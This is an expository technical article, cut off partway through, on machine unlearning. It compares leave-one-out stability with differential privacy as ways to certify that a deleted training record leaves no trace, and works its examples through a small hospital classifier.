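# Leave-one-out stability and differential privacy as routes to data-deletion guarantees

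## What a deletion guarantee promises, and the Gaussian classifier used to test it

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of particular training records from a model after training. Model owners sometimes need to remove poisoned or copyrighted examples, but the standard case is a request from one person. Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier, a program that sorts new patients into "ill" and "healthy" from a blood reading, and a patient whose records were used in training asks the hospital to remove them. In Europe she can rely on Article 17 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which obliges an organisation to erase personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, including withdrawn consent, with exceptions that cover some scientific research. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reproduced a real example in *Making AI Forget You*. One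 of them had received a notice from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million people, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn their data.

Suppose the hospital has four healthy patients with readings of 4, 5, 5 and 6, and four ill patients with readings of 7, 8, 9 and 12. The classifier stores the average of each group, 5 and 9. If the patient with the reading of 12 withdraws and the hospital deletes only her row from its files, the classifier still stores the 9. Anyone who knows the other three ill patients' readings can then recover hers by calculating 4 × 9 − 7 − 8 − 9 = 12.

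*Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) explains that training turns data into model parameters, so deleting the stored data does not change those parameters until somebody retrains the model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, accepts in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) that personal information may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. France's regulator, the CNIL, says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that people can therefore exercise their rights against the model as well as the training data, unless the model counts as anonymous. However, the cost of retraining may make a particular demand disproportionate. Article 17 sets no numerical test for how thoroughly a model must forget, so researchers have had to supply one.

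The standard of comparison is the model the hospital would have had if the patient had never been in the data. The retained set is the data without her record, and the retraining reference is the result of running the same training procedure on that set. For the ill group's average, the reference is 8. Many training procedures use random numbers, so two runs on the same data give different models. In that case, the reference is a distribution of models.

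Retraining meets this standard by construction, but it is often a poor option. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) point out in *Remember What You Want to Forget* that training a modern model may take weeks and use resources worth millions. The owner may also no longer have the data, because privacy rules can forbid keeping it indefinitely, as Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) observe in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*. In *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, Huang and Canonne (2023) add that keeping an archive only to serve deletion requests is itself a privacy risk, since the data could be stolen.

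A deletion guarantee is narrower than privacy in the ordinary sense, because it protects only people whose data has been deleted. Ginart and colleagues give the extreme case of a procedure that publishes its entire dataset. Such a procedure can still fully support deletion, because the next publication omits the deleted row.

### How close is close enough

Call the distribution of the model after deletion P, and the retraining reference Q. The two are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set W of possible models,

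P(W) ≤ e^ε · Q(W) + δ  and  Q(W) ≤ e^ε · P(W) + δ.

W is any property of the model that an observer might check, such as whether it labels a reading of 7 as ill. Take ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, so that e^ε is about 1.65. If retraining yields a classifier with that property 20% of the time, then deletion must yield one at most 34% of the time (1.65 × 0.20 + 0.01) and at least about 11.5% of the time ((0.20 − 0.01) / 1.65). If retraining never yields one, deletion may still do so up to 1% of the time, because δ is 0.01. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions must be identical.

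The parameter ε limits how confidently an observer can tell deletion from retraining. If δ = 0 and the observer initially thinks the two equally likely, inspecting the model can make them at most about 62% sure of either when ε = 0.5, but up to 99.3% sure when ε = 5. Huang and Canonne remark that deployed systems commonly run with ε well above 1, so a deletion certificate means little unless its ε is known.

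The guarantee is stated in terms of probabilities because parameters can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal the deleted record. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a linear model in which each training record affects one weight of its own. Training gives that weight a non-zero value if the record was present and exactly zero if it was absent. A deletion method that shrinks the weight to 0.0001 comes very close to the retrained model, but the non-zero weight still proves that the record was there. The hospital would face the same problem if it returned an average of 8.001 for the ill group.

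The hospital can solve this by adding Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise of the same width to its own figure and to the retrained one. No single value then gives the patient away, provided that the noise is wide compared with the gap between the two figures. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) uses the standard formula for Gaussian noise, which requires a standard deviation of about 6.2 times the gap at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01.

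### Two definitions of certified unlearning

Certified unlearning is deletion in which the model's owner can prove that the resulting output is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the retraining reference. Researchers define this guarantee in two ways, which differ in what they use as the reference.

Under the from-scratch definition, the reference is ordinary training on the retained set. Ginart and colleagues began with the strictest case, in which the deletion operation and training from scratch must have the same distribution, and suggested relaxing the equality to a bound on the distance. Guo and colleagues worked out such a relaxation. Write A for the training procedure, D for the dataset, x for the record to remove, and M for the removal mechanism, which may look at the trained model, the dataset and the record. They require

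P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ W) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D∖x) ∈ W) + δ,

together with the same inequality the other way round, for every dataset, every record in it and every set W.

The guarantee is hard to meet when training is deterministic. Retraining on the hospital's retained set gives 8 every time. Let W be every value other than 8. Retraining returns a value in W with probability zero, so deletion may do so with probability at most δ, and must therefore return exactly 8 at least 99% of the time. Adding noise to a value close to 8 doesn't help, because the result is almost never exactly 8. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by making training itself random, adding a random term to the quantity that training minimises. This reduces accuracy somewhat from the first day, even if nobody ever requests a deletion.

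Sekhari and colleagues avoid that price by changing the comparison. Their definition runs the same learn-then-delete procedure on both sides. Let S be the full dataset, U the set of records to delete, Ā the deletion procedure, and T(S) whatever statistics the owner stored to help with deletions. They require that

Ā(U, A(S), T(S))  and  Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U))

be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, where ∅ is an empty deletion request. The retraining reference is now what the whole procedure yields when the hospital trains on the retained set and then processes a request to delete nothing. The noise can sit inside Ā and so appear on both sides, and the training can stay deterministic. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, adopt this version largely for that reason, and note that with deterministic training a model for which nobody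 requests a deletion pays nothing.

However, the reference is now the model that the hospital would have put into use plus the deletion noise, so a bad deletion procedure makes the reference worse too. A procedure that ignores all its inputs and always returns the same useless classifier satisfies the learn-then-delete definition with ε = δ = 0, but fails the from-scratch definition. A certificate of this kind therefore needs a separate statement about accuracy, which Sekhari and colleagues provide by bounding the expected loss on new data.

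Whether the two definitions differ depends on how the owner handles an empty request. Huang and Canonne call a deletion procedure lazy if it returns the model unchanged when there is nothing to delete, and the two definitions coincide for lazy procedures. A Gaussian classifier trains deterministically, so the learn-then-delete definition is the natural one for it unless the owner adds noise during training.

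### Exact or approximate, passive or active

Exact unlearning gives a result identical to the retraining reference. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) defines this formally by requiring the distribution of models after deletion to equal the distribution after retraining. Approximate unlearning allows a positive ε or δ. For some models, exact unlearning takes almost no computation. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of an average, which can be updated by subtracting the departing values and renormalising. The hospital multiplies its average of 9 by 4 to recover the total of 36, subtracts 12, and divides the remaining 24 by 3 to get the new average of 8.

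The idea goes back to Cao and Yang, who showed, according to Warnecke and colleagues, that many learning models depend on the data only through sums. It helps much less with models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment behind neural networks, because each step depends on the ones before it and there is no running total from which to subtract one record's share.

Exact deletion also has to cover everything computed from the record. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) describes a predictor built on additive totals, where subtracting a record gives predictions bit-for-bit identical to retraining. The predictor groups its totals by the entries of a codebook, a fixed list of reference points. If the developer computed the codebook from data that included the deleted record, subtraction removes the record's label but leaves traces of its features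 in the codebook. The hospital would make the same mistake if it rescaled every reading by the spread of all eight patients' readings before training and kept the old scale after the deletion.

Deletion methods also differ in what the owner does to the model when a request comes in. Heinzler and colleagues call a method passive if it leaves the current model unchanged except for added noise, and active if it first moves the model towards the retrained one and then adds noise. A hospital using a passive method would release 9 plus enough noise to hide the distance to 8. With an active method, it might first correct the 9 to 8.1, so the noise would have to hide only a tenth of that distance. Exact subtraction corrects the 9 to exactly 8, so it needs no noise.

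Training under differential privacy adds enough randomness that no single record can affect the model much. This method is passive, meaning that it needs no stored statistics at deletion time, which Huang and Canonne emphasize because stored statistics can leak. Active methods need such statistics or the retained data. Guo and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and the effort of deletion, with retraining at one end, differential privacy at the other, and their own removal mechanism in the middle.

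### The class-conditional Gaussian classifier

The test model for comparing these options fits one Gaussian distribution, the multi-dimensional bell curve, to each class, and assigns a new case to the class that makes it most probable. Each record i consists of a vector xᵢ of d measurements and a class label. There are n records in all and nₖ in class k. Training computes a frequency, a mean and a covariance for each class, with the sums running over the records in class k:

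πₖ = nₖ / n

μₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ xᵢ

Cₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ (xᵢ − μₖ)(xᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ

The covariance Cₖ is a d × d table of how widely the measurements in the class spread and how they vary together. With a single measurement it is just the variance. To classify a new x, the model computes for every class the score

log πₖ − ½ log det Cₖ − ½ (x − μₖ)ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)

and picks the class with the highest score. The last term penalises distance from the class mean, measured in units of the class's own spread. The middle term counts against classes that spread their probability thinly, and the frequency favours common classes.

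The owner can keep a separate covariance matrix Cₖ for each class or pool them into one shared matrix, C = Σₖ πₖCₖ. With a shared matrix, the quadratic parts of the scores cancel and the boundary between two classes is a straight line or a flat plane, so the method is called linear discriminant analysis. With separate matrices the boundary curves, and the method is called quadratic discriminant analysis. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026), which uses Gaussian models of each class as stand-ins within an unlearning method, links its constructions to these two methods.

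Trained on the hospital's eight patients, the two versions classify a new patient with a reading of 6.5 differently. The healthy group has mean 5 and variance 0.5, the ill group has mean 9 and variance 3.5, and the classes are equally frequent. With the pooled variance of 2, the boundary lies halfway between the means, at 7, so the patient is classified as healthy. With separate variances, the patient scores about −2.6 for healthy and −2.2 for ill, and is classified as ill, because 6.5 is far from 5 relative to the healthy group's small spread. Separate covariances follow the data more closely, but each is estimated only from its own class's records, so a single record affects it more.

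Training needs very little from the data. For each class it is enough to keep the count nₖ, the sum sₖ = Σ xᵢ, and the sum of outer products Mₖ = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, since

μₖ = sₖ / nₖ  and  Cₖ = Mₖ / nₖ − μₖμₖᵀ.

These totals are the model's sufficient statistics: anyone who has them can rebuild the classifier without the raw data. With two classes and ten measurements they come to 132 numbers, whether the hospital has eight patients or eight million. For the ill group they are 4, 36 and 338. When the patient with the reading of 12 leaves, the hospital subtracts 1, 12 and 144 and has 3, 24 and 194, the same totals that the other three patients give by themselves. The mean becomes 8, the variance drops from 3.5 to 0.67, and the classifier is exactly the retrained one. (On a real computer the match is perfect only if the hospital keeps the totals as integers or in fixed-point form, because floating-point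 arithmetic rounds.)

The Gaussian classifier is useful as a test because anyone can compute the model retrained without the deleted data by hand, compare it with a noisier method's output, and measure the error the noise added. It is fair to object that the classifier hardly needs an approximate guarantee, since exact deletion takes so little compute.

The hospital may have discarded the totals, or distributed copies of the classifier that it cannot recall. It must then base its guarantee on the existing model, so it needs to know how much one record can change the output and which datasets that limit must cover. Leave-one-out stability and differential privacy are two ways to set the limit. Leave-one-out stability bounds the change when one record is removed, while differential privacy must hold for every pair of datasets that differ by one record.

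The amount of noise needed depends heavily on which datasets the guarantee must cover. Suppose readings can lie anywhere between 0 and 20. The patient who left had moved the ill group's average by 1. A patient with a reading of 20 in her place would have moved it by 3, from 8 to 11. If the three remaining readings could also take any value, they could all be 0, and one new record could then move the average by 5. Smaller groups allow larger shifts. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, hiding shifts of 1, 3 and 5 takes noise with standard deviations of about 6, 19 and 31, though readings only go up to 20.

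## The case for leave-one-out stability

Devroye, Rogers and Wagner obtained the first results on leave-one-out stability in the 1970s, long before machine unlearning existed. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) gave the definitions that unlearning papers now cite. The paper is about generalization, meaning how much worse a model does on new cases than on its training data. If dropping any one record hardly changes the model, its low training error cannot come from memorising individual records, so training error is a fair guide to its performance on new cases.

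Write D for a dataset of n records, D∖i for the same data without record i, and ℓ(A(D), z) for the loss (the size of the error) of the trained model on a case z. Each definition limits the change in loss to some number β. Hypothesis stability averages the change over random draws of the whole dataset and of a new case z:

E |ℓ(A(D), z) − ℓ(A(D∖i), z)| ≤ β  for every i.

Pointwise hypothesis stability also averages over datasets, but it measures the loss on the removed record zᵢ:

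E |ℓ(A(D), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(D∖i), zᵢ)| ≤ β  for every i.

Uniform stability averages over nothing, and takes the worst dataset, the worst removed record and the worst test case:

|ℓ(A(D), z) − ℓ(A(D∖i), z)| ≤ β  for every D, i and z.

In the hospital's ill group, removing the readings of 7, 8, 9 and 12 one at a time shifts the group average by 0.67, 0.33, 0 and 1, for an average shift of 0.5. If readings can lie anywhere from 0 to 20, the worst shift for a group of four is 5. A small average shift over patients and datasets doesn't guarantee a small shift for the particular patient who asks for deletion, so deletion guarantees need the uniform version of stability.

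The averaged versions of stability also bound the generalization gap, but more weakly. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, n is 10,000 and β is 1/n. With 99.9% confidence, Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem for uniform stability bounds the expected loss on new cases at 0.09 above the training loss. With the same β and confidence, their theorem for pointwise hypothesis stability allows a gap of 0.81. Hypothesis stability gives a similar bound relative to the leave-one-out error, which is the average loss when each record is predicted by a model trained without it.

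Some good learners fail the uniform test. The k-nearest-neighbours method, which labels a case by a vote among the k most similar records, has good hypothesis stability but only trivial uniform stability. Guo and colleagues point out that deleting a record from it is still easy. Classifiers scored only as right or wrong also fail the test, unless they ignore their data. The hospital's pooled classifier labels a reading of 6.8 healthy with the departed patient's record and ill without it, so the loss at 6.8 changes by 1, the maximum. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem by measuring the change in the numerical score behind the label.

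### Deriving the 2G/(μn) bound

Many learners that minimise a loss plus a penalty on large parameters are uniformly stable, with a β that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For deletion, it is more convenient to bound how far the parameters themselves move. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of such a bound in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*.

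Let R be the retained set after one record, f, has gone. Training on all the data minimises F_D, and retraining minimises F_R:

F_D(w) = (1/n) Σ_{i∈D} ℓᵢ(w) + r(w)

F_R(w) = (1/(n−1)) Σ_{i∈R} ℓᵢ(w) + r(w)

Here w is the vector of parameters, ℓᵢ is the loss on record i, and r is the penalty. The two minimisers are w_D and w_R. The proof assumes that every record's gradient ∇ℓᵢ has length at most G and that F_D is μ-strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative μ.

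The gradient of F_R is zero at w_R, so the penalty's gradient there must cancel the average gradient of the retained records:

∇r(w_R) = −(1/(n−1)) Σ_{i∈R} ∇ℓᵢ(w_R).

Substituting this into the gradient of F_D at the same point gives

∇F_D(w_R) = (1/n) [∇ℓ_f(w_R) − (1/(n−1)) Σ_{i∈R} ∇ℓᵢ(w_R)].

The bracket holds one record's gradient minus an average of gradients. Neither is longer than G, so ∇F_D(w_R) is at most 2G/n long. Since ∇F_D is zero at w_D, strong convexity gives

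μ‖w_R − w_D‖² ≤ ⟨∇F_D(w_R), w_R − w_D⟩ ≤ (2G/n) ‖w_R − w_D‖,

and dividing by the distance leaves

‖w_R − w_D‖ ≤ 2G/(μn).

If a prediction changes by at most L for each unit of movement in the parameters, it changes by at most 2GL/(μn).

The ill group's average, for example, minimises the mean of ½(w − xᵢ)² with no penalty, so μ is 1, and G is 20 for readings between 0 and 20. With n = 4 the bound is 10, twice the true worst case of 5. The extra factor of two is there because the bound allows for a penalty. Without one, the retained gradients sum to zero at w_R, the second half of the bracket vanishes, and the bound drops to G/(μn) = 5.

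The bound depends on the gradient limit G and the strong convexity constant μ. Squared loss has unbounded gradients unless the data and parameters are bounded. In many models μ comes mostly from the penalty, so a weak penalty gives a weak bound. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the bound does not apply to it.

### The exact shift in ridge regression

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty λ‖w‖², and for it Polat and colleagues replace the inequality with an identity. Record i has measurements aᵢ and target yᵢ, and the model predicts aᵢᵀw. Let A be the matrix whose rows are the aᵢᵀ, and y the list of targets. Because the objective averages over records, removing one rescales the penalty slightly relative to the data. The derivation therefore starts from a fit to all the data that already uses the scaling for n − 1 records:

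M = AᵀA + (n−1)λI,  ψ = M⁻¹Aᵀy.

The leverage of record i is hᵢ = aᵢᵀM⁻¹aᵢ, a number between 0 and 1 that is large when a record's measurements are unusual. The retrained weights w₋ᵢ solve (M − aᵢaᵢᵀ)w₋ᵢ = Aᵀy − aᵢyᵢ, which rearranges to

w₋ᵢ = ψ + M⁻¹aᵢ(aᵢᵀw₋ᵢ − yᵢ).

The bracket is the retrained model's error on the deleted record. Call it e₋ᵢ, and call the adjusted fit's error on the same record kᵢ = aᵢᵀψ − yᵢ. Multiplying the equation by aᵢᵀ and subtracting yᵢ gives e₋ᵢ = kᵢ + hᵢe₋ᵢ, and so

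e₋ᵢ = kᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

Removing the record moves the prediction for it by hᵢkᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), apart from a term λaᵢᵀM⁻¹w_D that accounts for the rescaled penalty. In the hospital's case, the only "measurement" is a constant 1 and λ is zero, so the reading of 12 has leverage hᵢ = 1/4 and error kᵢ = 9 − 12 = −3. After retraining, the error is −3/0.75 = −4, which equals 8 − 12, so the prediction moves by −1, from 9 to 8.

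The identity separates how closely a model fits a record from how much the model depends on it. A model may fit a record closely and still depend on it heavily, if the leverage is high, or fit it badly and barely depend on it. Since every term comes from the existing data, the owner can compute the shift for a given person without retraining.

### How close an unedited model already is

The strongest argument for the stability route is that the model's owner can wait until a deletion request arrives before correcting the model or adding noise. If a hospital trains on a million records with a strongly convex objective, its model lies within a few millionths of G/μ of the one it would get by retraining without any one record. The hospital can therefore train without noise and give patients the most accurate classifier available until someone asks for deletion. It then has only a tiny difference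 to correct or hide. However, this route requires a stable learner, and that requirement itself reduces accuracy.

Polat and colleagues measured how close an unedited model is to a retrained one, using 44,344 crystal structures from the Materials Project, a public database. They trained ridge models on 35,476 of the structures to predict formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements. For 200 deletion requests, they compared the exactly retrained model with several approximate deletion methods and with a control that left the model unchanged.

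In the smaller of their two models, which had 2,048 features, deleting a crystal changed the prediction for it by a median of 0.005 electronvolts per atom, while the retrained model's typical error on such crystals was about 0.18. The untouched model's squared error on the deleted crystals was 0.932 times the retrained model's at the median. Methods that deliberately raise the error on the deleted record ended up much further from the retrained model than the untouched model was. Gradient ascent, the crudest of them, produced 3.08 times the retrained model's error and also made predictions on unrelated crystals 8% worse.

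However, the bound does not explain that result. With λ = 10⁻⁶, μ is 2 × 10⁻⁶, and 2G/(μn) is about 28G. Even if G were only 0.36, roughly the gradient for a record that the model misses by 0.18, the bound on the shift in predictions would be about 10 electronvolts per atom, some 2,000 times the measured change. These models are stable on the data that Polat and colleagues tried, but certifying them would require the exact identity or a much stronger penalty.

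A model with 8,192 features and a penalty 100 times weaker predicted held-out crystals more accurately but was less stable. Deletion changed its predictions by more on 172 of the same 200 requests, with a median change of 0.015. Both experiments kept the feature scaling computed from data that included the deleted crystal, so the retrained models were not entirely independent of it.

Polat and colleagues also explain why a model may still predict a deleted record well after retraining. If the retained set contains a close relative of that record, the retrained model's error on the deleted record is at most its error on the relative, plus the change in its predictions between the two, plus the difference between their true values. They tested this on synthetic data with 90 families of similar points and 160 isolated points. When the deleted point was the only member of its family, the median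 retraining loss was 0.326 times the model's ordinary test error. It fell to 0.041 when one relative remained and 0.020 when fifteen did.

A patient whose identical twin stays in the data should therefore expect the hospital's model to keep predicting her readings accurately, even after her own records are perfectly deleted. But the experiment measures the retrained model's accuracy, not its distance from the original. For 104 of the 200 records deleted in the crystal study, the bigger model had both a lower retraining loss and a larger prediction change.

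### Why a small shift is not enough

None of this yet gives a certificate. With a deterministic learner, deletion must return exactly the retrained model almost every time, so even a difference in the twentieth decimal place violates this requirement, as the leftover weight of 0.0001 did in the example from Guo and colleagues.

More data does not fix this. With a million ill patients, one reading moves the average by at most 0.00002, but an observer who knows the others can still recover it by subtraction. The same attack works on models with many parameters. The gradients of the retained records and the penalty sum to zero at the retrained optimum, but at the old optimum they leave a residue equal to the deleted record's gradient with its sign reversed. In the hospital example, the retained readings leave (9 − 7) + (9 − 8) + (9 − 9) = 3, and adding this to the old average of 9 gives the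 deleted reading, 12. In a linear model, a record's gradient points along its vector of measurements, so the direction of even a tiny residue can reveal those measurements.

Guo and colleagues first shrink the residue with one Newton step, which treats the loss as locally quadratic. For least squares the loss is quadratic, so the step lands exactly on the retrained model and needs no noise. For logistic regression a residue remains, which they bound by 1/(λ²(n−1)) when records have length at most 1. They hide it with the random term in their training objective, which they spread widely enough that a residue of this size barely changes the probability of any resulting model.

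The other option is to randomise at deletion time to meet the learn-then-delete definition. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) runs gradient descent on the retained set from the existing model, bounds the remaining distance to the retrained optimum, and adds Gaussian noise to cover it. Stability means the existing model is already close to that optimum, so fewer steps are needed. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) uses the stability bound for strongly convex losses directly. Its deletion procedure usually returns a random point from a small ball around the existing model, and occasionally one from a larger ball around the retrained model. The bound ensures that the larger ball contains the smaller one, so every output possible after deletion is also possible after retraining, and the guarantee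 holds with δ = 0.

### Total-variation stability and exact unlearning

Ullah, Mai and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*, define stability in terms of the distribution of a training procedure's random output. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. A training procedure is ρ-TV-stable if adding or removing one record from any dataset changes the distribution of its output by at most ρ in this distance. This is equivalent to (0, ρ)-indistinguishability for every pair of neighbouring datasets. The hospital's plain average has ρ = 1, the worst possible value.

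Unlike the bounds on parameters, a small ρ leads to exact unlearning. This works through a coupling, a way of drawing from two distributions jointly so that each draw is correct by itself. For distributions at distance ρ, the best coupling makes the two draws coincide with probability 1 − ρ. A released model can therefore usually be kept unchanged as a valid draw from the retraining distribution.

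Suppose the hospital adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 5 to the averages it publishes, and it published 10 when the true average was 9. Without the departed patient, the noise would be centred on 8. A value of 10 is 0.94 times as likely under this new distribution as under the old one, so the hospital keeps it with probability 0.94. Otherwise it replaces the 10 with 7, its mirror image about 8.5, the midpoint of the two averages. A value that is more likely under the new distribution always stays. The result has exactly the distribution that retraining would give, although the published number stays the same in about 92% of cases.

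For an average, this saves no work, because the hospital must compute the 8 to run the test. It does save work for long runs of gradient descent, where the hospital cannot subtract a record's contribution because each step depends on the ones before it.

One of Ullah and colleagues' two training procedures takes each step on a small random batch of records and stores which records each batch contained. If the deleted record was never in a batch, the model stays unchanged. Otherwise, training restarts from the first affected step. For k insertions or deletions, the chance of any retraining is at most 2kρ. The drawback is that all the batches together contain only ρn records. At n = 60,000 and ρ = 0.1, that is 6,000 records, a tenth of one pass through the data.

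The other procedure also adds Gaussian noise to every step. When a record is deleted, the procedure replaces it with a random one in each batch that contained it, recomputes that step's gradient, and runs the keep-or-mirror test. At the first failure, it mirrors the step and retrains from there. With T steps, the chance of retraining after k changes is at most kρ√T/4, so at ρ = 0.01 and T = 400 a single deletion triggers retraining at most 5% of the time. The factor √T comes from testing step by step, which is easier than coupling the whole run at once but doesn't use all of the overlap.

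The paper also proves that for ρ below 1/n, no TV-stable procedure can guarantee accuracy better, up to a constant factor, than returning the same model regardless of the data. It tests the noisy method with logistic regression on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with 300 deletions and 300 insertions. More noise meant fewer retrainings, and a standard deviation of around 0.1 reduced the number considerably with little loss of accuracy. However, training was light, at 200 steps of 50 images, so even without noise a given image had only about a 15% chance of being used in training.

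Ullah and Arora (2023), in *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning*, improved the trade-off between accuracy and retraining by storing partial sums of the gradients in a tree. In their analysis, logistic regression on n records can process a deletion with about n^(3/4) gradient computations, and error still falls at the same rate with more data. For a million records, that is about 32,000 computations, ignoring constants and logarithms. Yin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization*, extended the idea to models, including language models, that many devices train together without pooling their data. Their methods took up to 56.1% less cumulative time than retraining, so even the best case took nearly half as long as starting again.

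Exact deletion here applies to the saved state as well as the model, so the records of batches and steps must also look as they would after retraining. The owner must store these records throughout.

### Predicting the retrained model's outputs

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, uses a different notion of stability for a different purpose: to predict what the retrained model would output, without building it. Give each training record a weight from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), and let f be some output of the trained model, such as its loss on a test sentence, as a function of all n weights. Expand f as a Taylor series around the point where every record is present, and collect the coefficients of order r in a table T⁽ʳ⁾. The output is α-stable if, for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1,

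‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ,

where the left side is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. Deletion may change the output substantially under this definition, provided that the higher-order terms die away fast enough for the first few to predict the change.

Before any deletion request, the owner runs training along many random directions in the space of weights, carrying short polynomials through the computation in place of numbers. The results compress the Taylor coefficients, which are too numerous to store. For a request to remove d records, a quick calculation returns an estimate whose error is at most ε·α(4√d) with probability 1 − δ. Here ε is the precision and δ the failure rate; unlike in differential privacy, neither measures indistinguishability. Training time, prediction time and storage all grow by a factor of roughly log(1/δ)/ε².

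That factor hides large constants. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the settings in Gunn's proof require about 82,000 training runs. His experiment used 500, on microgpt, a very small language model trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names. When he removed the 18 names containing an "x" and predicted the model's loss on "max", the estimates that included higher-order terms were more accurate than the linear one. The coefficients also shrank fast enough to satisfy the stability condition. Gunn calls these experiments extremely minimal. He did not test how α grows with model or dataset size, and any use with a large model would depend on that growth.

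Unlike earlier methods for deep learning, the scheme uses no surrogate model, so its error can in principle be made as small as the owner wants, given enough resources. But Gunn warns that it does not amount to unlearning by itself and that naive use can harm privacy. The scheme leaves the original weights unchanged, and its stored results still depend on the deleted records. Its predicted outputs are also only close to those of a retrained model, so they have the same weakness as the hospital's 8.001.

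## The case for differential privacy

An owner who relies on stability has to correct the model, hide the remaining difference and publish the result for every deletion request. Differential privacy moves that work to training, before anyone sees the model. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) reports that Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have adopted it.

A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set W of possible outputs,

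P(A(D) ∈ W) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ W) + δ.

D and D′ are interchangeable, so the inequality must hold in both directions. Certified unlearning uses the same inequality, but differential privacy requires it to hold in advance for every such pair of datasets. The probabilities come only from the procedure's own random numbers, so a deterministic procedure can satisfy the definition (with δ below 1) only by ignoring its data.

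"Differ in one record" can mean either that D′ is D with a record removed or that D′ is D with one record replaced. Dong and colleagues use replacement, which Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, call "bounded" differential privacy. Deletion calls for the removal definition, because under replacement the hospital could claim only that its model resembles one trained with some other patient in the departed patient's place. A removal guarantee implies a replacement guarantee with about twice the ε, because replacing a record means removing one and adding another.

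### A limit on guessing

Suppose the hospital publishes a noisy average for its ill group, and an observer wants to know whether the patient with the reading of 12 was in the data. Dong and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. The observer already knows the other patients' readings, the value 12 and the hospital's code, and uses the published average to answer yes or no.

Let W be the set of outputs that lead to a yes. By the definition, a rule that wrongly answers yes with probability α when she was absent can correctly answer yes with probability at most e^ε·α + δ when she was present. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, an observer who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate detects her at most 9.2% of the time, compared with 5% for blind guessing. At ε = 5, the definition allows a detection rate of 99.4% with the same false-alarm rate.

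Further releases from the same data weaken the privacy guarantee. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2007) gives the basic rule that t releases, each (ε, δ)-private, are together (tε, tδ)-private. A hospital that publishes counts, means and covariances therefore has to divide one privacy budget among them.

### Global sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

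How much noise a quantity needs depends on its global sensitivity, the largest change that one record can cause in any dataset:

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ over all D and D′ that differ in one record.

Suppose readings lie between 0 and 20. The average of the ill group is awkward to use because one patient can change it by 10 in a group of two, and removing the only patient in a group leaves no average. The total is easier because one patient changes it by at most 20, whatever the size of the group.

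The Gaussian mechanism publishes f(D) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this is the familiar 6.2 times Δ, or 124 for the total. That swamps a group of four, but on the total of a million patients it shifts the average by about 0.0001. (The count needs noise too, but its sensitivity is only 1.)

Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, show that this formula wastes noise. For each possible output, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability density with the record and without it. If the record moves f by D, this logarithm is itself Gaussian, with mean D²/2σ² and variance D²/σ². The usual proof requires it to stay below ε except with probability δ. That is stricter than necessary, because an output whose ratio only just exceeds e^ε uses up very little of δ. Balle and Wang's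 exact condition is

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. A computer solves it for σ almost instantly. In the hospital's case the answer is 3.15 times Δ, about half the standard formula's noise, even though the ratio exceeds e^ε for nearly 8% of outputs. The noise on the four-patient average falls from 31 to about 16, which is still useless when readings stop at 20.

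The proof of the standard formula also covers only ε below 1. For large ε the formula gives too little noise, because σ can't shrink faster than 1/√ε, as Balle and Wang prove.

### Gaussian differential privacy

A single pair (ε, δ) describes the Gaussian mechanism poorly, because the same noise satisfies a different δ for every ε. Dong and colleagues replace the pair with one number, μ, which has nothing to do with the class means or the strong convexity constant. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling D from D′ by its output is at least as hard as telling a Gaussian centred on 0 from one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1, from a single draw. An observer with false-alarm rate α then has a detection rate of at most

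Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ).

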